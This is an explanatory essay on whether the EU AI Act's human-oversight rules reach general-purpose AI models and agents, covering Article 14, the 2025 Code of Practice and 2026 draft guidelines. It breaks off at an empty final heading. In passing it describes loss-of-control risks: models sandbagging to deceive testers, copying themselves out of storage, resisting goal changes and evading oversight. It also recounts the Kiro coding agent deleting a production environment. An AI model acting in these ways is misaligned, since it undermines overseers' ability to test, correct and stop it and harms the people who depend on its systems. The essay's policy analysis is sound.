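# Human oversight of general-purpose AI models and agents under the EU AI Act

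## What Article 14 requires and whom it binds (the text of 2024)

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop an AI system while it runs, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal class that depends largely on the use for which a company sells the system. The oversight gap is that Article 14 does not cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, or AI agents outside the high-risk class. The Act does not define "agent"; here it means an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human involvement.

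Article 14 is in Chapter III, which regulates high-risk AI systems. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models are regulated in Chapter V, which lawmakers wrote late in the process. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the bill was already before the Council and the European Parliament. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. Tech Policy Press, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, considers the result a point in the law's favour because the institutions revised the bill in response to a technological shift during negotiations. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the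 EU AI Act* (2026), point out that the core of the Act follows European product safety law, while the GPAI rules depart from it.

Product safety law sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a product with a known use, such as a lift or a pacemaker. ChatGPT has no single known use. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how regulators noticed that some AI systems lack an intended purpose and decided, after intense debate, to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the model. The think tank defends this choice because companies that build on someone else's model have little control over behaviour fixed by the original training, and because applications will multiply faster than agencies can inspect them. These are good reasons to have rules for models, but they don't explain why the Act doesn't require anyone to be able to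 stop the finished product.

### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. According to *Recital 97*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

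Agents count as systems under this distinction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that an agent contains at least a GPAI model and will usually have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The model inside is still regulated. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product has the duties for models in addition to those for systems.

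The Act divides those duties between two main roles. The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an employer does with hiring software it has bought. Someone who uses an agent for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It applies only where those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is based on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control,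 and justice and democratic processes.

Nearly every entry in *Annex III*, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, concerns systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Classification therefore starts from these documents. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first steps are to determine whether something is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified.

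An agent built on a GPAI model might be able to read files, search the web, run programs and send e-mail. If a software company sells it for writing code, it is not high-risk and Article 14 does not apply, because Annex III has no entry for writing code and the agent is not part of any regulated product. If the company then markets the same agent, with its software unchanged, for screening job applicants, the agent becomes high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment and expressly includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

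The hiring agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page include a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. It also classes a background-check tool as high-risk where a person formally reviews the files but the risk score heavily influences who advances in practice.

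Article 6(3) exempts some systems within the listed areas if they pose no significant risk of harm. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. In the Commission's view, a tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, and so is one that checks a lawyer's bar number against the official register. A system is not exempt if it profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work by automated means. An agent that reads CVs and evaluates the applicants is unlikely to qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but under the 2024 text they must document their reasoning, register the system and give the documentation to authorities on request.

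A customer can also make a system high-risk. Suppose an employer buys the coding agent and uses it to sort job applications. Under Article 25, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's role and all its duties. The original seller must then cooperate, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

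In the third sale, the same agent is sold as a general assistant for office work, with no stated limit on its use. The brochure neither mentions hiring nor excludes it. Of the three sales, this one is closest to what a general-purpose agent is, and it is the only one in dispute. Gardhouse and colleagues regard the law as unsettled on whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing the agent's purpose in terms outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how customers use it. The Commission addressed the point only in draft guidelines of May 2026.

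### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The duties are fairly concrete for the hiring agent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, shows no change to the 2024 wording.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its human-machine interface, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing the system before sale is therefore not enough. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found it far from evident what "effectively" demands in practice. The technical standard that should spell this out was still under development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) published a non-binding guide to the article.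 AESIA (2025) illustrates the requirement's purpose with a smart insulin pump. A faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the system proposes a wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That term covers uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For an agent, this could be a wide category. But paragraph 2 applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so the foreseeable misuse of a coding agent does not bring it under Article 14.

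Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is the article's only mention of autonomy. A hiring agent that rejects applicants on its own therefore needs stronger measures than one that drafts a shortlist. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hiring agent's provider might add a screen where every rejection waits for approval, and might also state in the instructions that a recruiter should review a sample each week. The text does not rank the two types of measure, so providers have considerable room to leave oversight to their customers.

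Paragraph 4, the article's central provision, requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three of these concern knowledge. The recruiter in charge of the hiring agent must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. Finally, she must be able to interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing what an applicant's score of 72 means.

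The remaining two abilities are powers over the agent. The recruiter must be able to decide not to use it in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene while it operates, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Halting safely is trivial for software that only displays a ranking, but not for an agent halfway through sending four hundred rejection letters, because stopping it does not recall the letters already sent.

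Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not require anyone to review each output before it takes effect. For example, the text allows a recruiter to have a stop button and never use it. Only paragraph 5 goes further, and it covers only remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

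### The deployer's part

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign people to oversee the system, which design alone does not do. Under paragraph 2, these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the deployer must give them the necessary support. Paragraph 5 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If an employer has reason to think that the hiring agent, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

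Much depends on how seriously employers take the words "authority" and "support". Melanie Fink, a professor of European law whose commentary on Article 14 appeared in May 2026, judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her argument. Fink studies public authorities, where she finds that civil servants are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack both the understanding and the time to influence them. She also holds that people are not good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs and are better suited to giving those affected a hearing. If she is right, the override in paragraph 4 is weakest when the recruiter has to spot a wrong score among hundreds of plausible ones.

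### What model providers owe instead

Chapter V sets different duties for providers of GPAI models. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires all of them to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that want to build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

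Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission can designate other models based on criteria that include access to tools. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

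Articles 53 and 55 do not require that a person be able to watch a running model, override it or switch it off. Article 53 comes closest, because it requires model providers to give system providers the documentation they need to meet their own obligations. The company selling the hiring agent can use this documentation to work out what a recruiter needs to know, while the company selling the coding agent receives the same documentation but has no Article 14 duty to meet. Article 55 lets providers choose how to mitigate systemic risks, and a provider might well choose human oversight. The detail came later, in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025.

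It makes sense to place the oversight duty on the finished system rather than the model, because a model on its own has no user, screen or setting, so a duty to let someone oversee it in use would have little to apply to. But this reasoning does not justify exempting the coding agent, which is a finished system, acts in the world, and lacks the duty solely because of its purpose.

### Rules that reach every agent

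Article 5 is one of two other articles that apply to the coding agent regardless of class. It bans certain practices, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation, and the 2026 amendments added two prohibitions, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records. A company may not sell an agent for any of these purposes, whatever it calls the agent, but an ordinary coding agent will not involve any of them.

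Article 50 is more relevant in daily business. The European Commission's text of *Article 50* requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* expressly includes agents among these systems. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form, with exceptions such as assistance with standard editing. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for marking by older systems that ended on 2 December, and breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A programmer who receives an e-mail from the coding agent must therefore be able to learn that an AI sent it, but Article 50 doesn't give her or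 the agent's owner any means of stopping further e-mails.

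## The Future Society's report and the Code of Practice (June and July 2025)

Two documents from the summer of 2025 are relevant to the coding agent that Article 14 leaves out. In June, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published *Ahead of the Curve*, a report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet on how the AI Act applies to agents. It recommends that people be able to shut an agent down and approve its riskier steps in advance. In July, the European Commission published the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of GPAI models can meet their duties under the Act. The Code carries more legal weight than the report but requires neither of these measures.

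### One agent, two chapters of the Act

Staes-Polet described the report's method in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (2025), two months before publication. The two researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and sorted the governance measures they found under the articles of the Act. They catalogued the measures but did not test how well they work. Werner (2025), in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, mistakenly credits the report to the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

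Oueslati and Staes-Polet treat an agent as a GPAI model with added scaffolding, software that lets the model plan over many steps and use tools. Scaffolding lets the coding agent's model run the code it writes, read the error message and try again, instead of only writing code for a programmer to copy. Gilmurray's podcast episode on the report, *Governing AI Agents*, gives two reasons why scaffolding raises the risk. An agent can carry out a long series of actions with few human checks, and its access to tools means that its mistakes take effect in the world before anyone has read its output.

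An agent is a system with a model inside it, so Chapters III and V of the Act can both apply. The hiring agent falls under both, but the coding agent falls only under Chapter V, through its model. In April 2025 Staes-Polet said it was an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk, but expected that they would in many cases. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* supports the view that both chapters can apply, but only for the typical agent, because people use the term "agent" for different things. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules that providers of agents must follow alongside the AI Act.

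For an agent outside the high-risk class, the report relies mainly on the duties of the company that made the model. According to Gilmurray's account of the argument, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the model's use in agents, including agents that other companies build. Oueslati and Staes-Polet leave open whether adding scaffolding legally counts as modifying the model. If it does, the company that adds it could take on some of the model provider's duties.

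### Four groups of measures

The report divides its measures into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical deployment controls and human oversight. Risk assessment involves working out how an agent with particular permissions could cause harm, then testing the agent, for instance by having experts try to make it misbehave. The transparency tools include identifiers that show something is an agent, live monitoring with automatic alerts, activity logs and acceptable use policies. Technical controls block harmful sequences of actions, even when each step looks harmless, and provide an emergency shutdown. Human oversight consists of checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's approval, and permissions, which limit the tools and data it can use.

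Each measure involves the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. The table shows how the report divides five of the measures among these three, according to Gilmurray.

| Measure | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Maps the broad ways in which the model could cause harm | Writes specific scenarios for its own agent | Assesses the effect on people's rights where it uses the agent |
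| Live monitoring | Builds the core tools and may suggest alert thresholds | Adjusts the thresholds to the application | Uses the monitoring, reports problems and suspends the agent if needed |
| Emergency shutdown | Builds the basic mechanism | Installs it and decides when and how to use it | Tests it, trains staff and records each shutdown |
| Checkpoints | Builds the basic mechanism | Chooses what triggers a pause | Makes sure that reviewers know enough to decide |
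| Permissions | Builds the permission system | Sets the permissions that the agent's job requires | Reviews the settings against actual use |

Ideally, the shutdown in this scheme cuts the agent's access to outside services, saves its state so that engineers can find out what went wrong, and moves it to a safe fallback mode. This would help define the phrase "in a safe state" in Article 14. A checkpoint comes earlier. The provider might make the coding agent pause before deleting a database, or after it has run unsupervised for a set time.

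Checkpoints are difficult to set well. Too many slow the agent down and lead reviewers to approve requests without reading them, but with too few, dangerous requests never reach a person. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because the logs of an agent that handles e-mail, calendars and bank accounts amount to surveillance data. But if a provider promises its customers minimal logging, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the agent did.

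Staes-Polet assigns particular responsibility to model providers because they have the most money and technical expertise. However, Gardhouse and colleagues, whose paper extends the report's analysis, point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools and surroundings. The system provider and the deployer need to address those remaining risks, but Article 14 does not oblige either of them to do so for the coding agent. Article 55 gives the model provider's share of the work a firmer basis, but only for models with systemic risk, and its practical effect on oversight depends largely on the Code.

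### Loss of control in the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter's ten commitments concern only GPAI models with systemic risk. An early recital states that the chapter does not apply to AI systems, but that providers should consider the software into which they can foresee others building the model.

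A provider that signs must first identify the systemic risks of its model. Four are mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Appendix 1.4, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The wording resembles the powers in Article 14, but the drafters had in mind a larger-scale risk, from models that deceive people, copy themselves, seek power or resist changes to their goals. A hiring agent that a recruiter cannot halt because its stop button is broken is a defective product, not an example of this risk.

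The appendices also list sources of systemic risk for providers to consider when identifying risks. Appendix 1.3.1 includes "capabilities to evade human oversight", along with the capabilities to operate autonomously, plan far ahead and use tools. Appendix 1.3.3 adds the "level of human oversight" and gives the model's degree of autonomy as an example. A provider that expects customers to run its model for hours without supervision should therefore treat that lack of supervision as a possible source of systemic risk, although the Code sets no minimum level of supervision.

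The Code deals with agents best in its rules on testing. Under Appendix 3.2, providers must test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, based on the products they plan for it and known uses of similar models. For the coding agent's model, this means testing it on long tasks with files and software, since a model that behaves well when answering single questions may behave differently over two hundred steps. Providers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the provider searches for them and finds none or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

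Under Commitment 4, the provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that someone might circumvent. The provider may go on developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

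This is the Code's strongest provision on control, since it can keep a dangerous model off the market altogether. However, the provider sets the tiers itself, though it must show its reasoning to the AI Office. The decision also applies to the whole model, so it doesn't help a programmer who wants to stop one agent from deleting the wrong files.

Measure 5.1 comes closer to her problem. It requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that hold up when people try to defeat them, and gives eight examples. Point 7 lists techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as identifiers, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Point 8 lists emerging methods, such as making a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) transparent or preventing a model from subverting its other safeguards. A provider can follow the measure without using any of these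 if its other mitigations are appropriate to the risk.

After releasing a model, a provider must monitor how it behaves, including in any agent the provider has built on it, such as a coding product. This monitoring is meant to check whether the systemic risk is still acceptable, and the suggested methods range from user feedback to privacy-preserving logs. The provider may have to update its risk report if the model is given new tools or used in new ways in AI systems. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, including by copying itself out of secure storage, the provider must normally send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

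Commitment 8 also uses the word "oversight". Its "systemic risk oversight" means that a board committee, or a similar independent body, supervises how the company manages risk, not that someone watches an agent. A second role, "support and monitoring", might go to a chief risk officer who is not also in charge of research or products. These arrangements are useful because the people who decide whether to release a model often benefit from releasing it. But they don't ensure that users can interrupt an agent the company sells.

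### What a signature changes

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In the Code's statement of objectives, Samwald and colleagues note that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a harmonised standard, meaning that authorities must assume these providers meet the law until someone shows otherwise. Commentators describe the Code's legal effect more loosely, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the Code gives this presumption.

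A provider that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act. It must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them, which probably takes more explaining and leaves the outcome less certain. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to prove. The timetable is the same for providers that sign and those that don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

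Most of the large Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta's refusal has a limited effect on loss of control, because Article 55 still obliges the provider of any model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. However, Meta has not committed itself to the Code's particular tests, tiers and deadlines.

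The narrow scope of the chapter is a bigger weakness than the missing signature. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the chairs say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic risk duties. They urged the Commission to keep that number small, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The chapter doesn't cover an agent built on a less capable model, however much access its owner gives it.

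Even for the most advanced models, the chapter covers only systemic risks. These must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Many agent failures are more ordinary. In December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, the systems a running service depends on. Such an accident can be very expensive for a company and its customers without meeting all three conditions. The Code does not require the obvious precaution, a checkpoint before deletion.

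### The missing stop button

None of the ten commitments sets a procedure for supervising a running agent or requires an emergency stop. The drafters mention shutting a model down in their definition of loss of control, but not in their list of measures against it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight, including the duties of model providers, is ill-suited to autonomous systems, though they credit the Code with extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack.

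Several agents can cause harm together even when no single output is harmful. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (May 2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Code acknowledges this but does not explain what mitigation it requires or whether model providers are responsible at all. This is slightly too harsh, since Measure 5.1 mentions identifiers, protocols and monitoring tools for agents, though it does not make clear which of them a provider needs.

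There are good reasons to leave the choice open. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and want providers to get credit for achieving equal or better results by other means. Providers still can't pick whatever is cheapest, because under the recitals appropriate measures should in many cases be at least state of the art. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard of practice.

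Chain-of-thought monitoring shows the risk of requiring a specific technique in the rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If the Code had made this method compulsory in 2025, providers would now have to keep using it even as it became less useful. Instead, Measure 7.5 gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what a provider should report to the AI Office, so that regulators can judge whether safeguards still work.

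This argument applies to prescribing techniques, but not to requiring a result. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make interruption possible and leaves the method to them. The Code lists specific security measures in Appendix 4, including multi-factor authentication, strong encryption, and checks at least every six months on who can access unreleased models. A provider may use alternatives if they achieve the same objectives. The drafters could have treated emergency stops the same way.

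A better defence of the drafters is that they had to work within Article 55, which concerns models, and so had little room to regulate the finished agent. Their statement refers generally to "challenging legal constraints". But even a rule confined to model providers could have required them to supply shutdown and permission tools to the companies that build agents, as Oueslati and Staes-Polet had proposed a month earlier. Point 5 of Measure 5.1 mentions offering tools that others can use to mitigate systemic risk, but only as another example.

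## Whether agents are high-risk, and whether Article 14 suits them (spring and summer 2026)

The Code of Practice does not require a stop button, so Article 14 is the main rule in the AI Act that does. How many agents it covers depends on how authorities interpret the high-risk class, and the European Commission published a draft interpretation in May 2026. That spring and summer, two groups of researchers examined whether Article 14 could work for the agents it covers.

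The European Commission sees no need for a separate legal category for agents. Its help page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, states that the existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require developers to build safeguards into an agent. A model's autonomy can also be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

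None of this brings the coding agent under Article 14. The Commission also describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

### The agent with no stated limit

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a general-purpose AI system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Authorities would consider the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or sales pitch promote them.

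The agent sold as a general office assistant, with no stated limit on its use, would fail this test. It can read and rank CVs, and a manager with a vacancy will predictably ask it to. The Commission would treat recruitment as part of its intended purpose, so the provider would have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides what to do with it, and therefore defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. On that approach, the employer who asks the office assistant to sort job applications would have to make it comply with Article 14. The Commission's draft puts the duty on the seller first, unless the seller has properly excluded such uses. This is more practical, because the seller can build a way to interrupt the agent and most employers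 cannot.

The draft has a legal weakness, however. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Commission notes in paragraph 10 that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Yet two paragraphs later it uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. A provider could argue in court that it never intended its assistant for hiring, and that failing to mention a use is not the same as specifying it. The likely reply is that a company advertising an agent for any office task has specified hiring too. This seems the better argument, but the guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

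The guidelines are not yet final, as far as the Commission's published pages show. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft awaiting formal adoption, after a consultation that ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The vendor expects national authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, so a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons.

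If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the oversight gap will shrink, but a provider will have a fairly easy way to avoid Article 14. It can exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses in all its materials and stop advertising to personnel departments. Paragraph 12 requires limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across those materials, but it does not require the provider to block the excluded uses in the software. The office assistant could then keep its access to files, e-mail and payments without Article 14 applying to it.

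Providers that want to sell to employers, schools or banks can't avoid high-risk classification this way without losing those customers, so the draft should bring some general-purpose agents under Article 14. It doesn't bring in the coding agent, whose materials are all about code. The draft covers only systems, so GPAI models themselves stay outside Article 14.

### Later dates and a duty to help

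Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its second recital, the burden on companies is heavy partly because of late technical standards and partly because of delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

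Until December 2027, then, the company selling the hiring agent may leave out the stop button without breaching Article 14. Some systems will be exempt for longer because, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Most agents may not keep this exemption for long because providers update them so often, but much depends on what counts as a significant change.

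The Omnibus also specified in Article 25(2) how an original provider must help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. Where relevant, the original provider must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, for instance for testing. An employer that converts the coding agent into a hiring tool would need all of this to work out what a recruiter can safely leave to it.

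The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly ruled out such a change. Together with the draft guidelines, this exception gives companies two reasons to exclude high-risk uses. The exclusion keeps their agent out of the high-risk class, and it spares them from having to help a customer who ignores it. That customer would have to make sure that an agent it did not build and may not understand complies with Article 14. Perhaps the employer should buy a different product, which the exception at least encourages.

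### Following and stopping an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 will work for the agents it covers. They focus on high-risk agents that also run on a model with systemic risk, where the Act is strictest. Their main objection is that paragraph 4 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. That control requires that a person can understand what the system is doing in time to react, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

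Speed and scale make the first of these difficult. A hiring agent might split its work among several subagents that search for references, compare CVs and write to applicants at the same time. Actions would appear faster than the recruiter could read them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions, so even at a slower pace she might not be able to tell which action was a mistake.

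Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. This is a better argument against automatic shutdown than against Article 14, since a recruiter can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw. But she has to notice the problem first, and the agent's speed can make that difficult.

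Their argument about irreversible actions is harder to answer. Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", and undoing an agent's work requires an earlier safe state to return to. If the agent has already placed an order, there may be no such state. Careful design can avoid some of these cases. For example, the provider could hold rejection letters in an outbox for a day, so that stopping the agent also stops the letters. But an agent that must respond within seconds, such as one that trades or manages a power supply, cannot use such a delay.

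In their article for Tech Policy Press, Gardhouse and Oueslati also fault Article 14 for treating oversight as a matter of human attention, when control of agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. The criticism is only partly fair, because Article 14(4) mentions detecting anomalies and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs. But neither provision specifies how a provider should turn ten thousand logged actions into a warning that a recruiter can act on.

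### Who has to do the overseeing

Gardhouse and colleagues find a further weakness in how the Act divides oversight duties. The Act lets the provider leave oversight measures to the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues find nothing in it that clearly obliges the deployer to implement those measures, especially complex ones, and they conclude that deployers are not required to do so.

That conclusion is too strong, because they accept that deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions require a recruiter to review fifty rejections a week, an employer that reviews none has not followed them. The doubt is more serious where the instructions are vague or require something expensive, such as a 24-hour monitoring team.

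Companies that build agents on someone else's model also lack information. To help a recruiter interpret scores and recognise failures, the provider of the hiring agent needs to know how the underlying model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the disclosures that Article 53 requires from model providers too coarse for this. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, offers another way to get this information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply fully. It is unclear how much a small software company could obtain from a large model developer in such a negotiation.

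### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported that the agent had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper also reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder.

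Amazon disputes the explanation and attributes the incident to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Gardhouse and Oueslati call the incident a "13-hour AWS regional outage", which implies a much larger event than the one Amazon describes.

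The two sides disagree less about what went wrong with oversight. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, though they normally would. Amazon told the newspaper that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

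Kiro is a coding agent, so Article 14 would not have applied to it even if the high-risk rules had been in force. The case is mixed evidence on whether the article's approach suits agents. A stop button would have been little use once the environment was gone, which supports the argument about irreversible actions. But there is no sign that the agent worked too fast for anyone to follow, and an ordinary precaution, a second approval before a destructive change, was missing. Amazon made the tool and still did not limit the agent's permissions properly when using it. A customer who knows the tool less well might well do worse.

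### The case for keeping the law as it is

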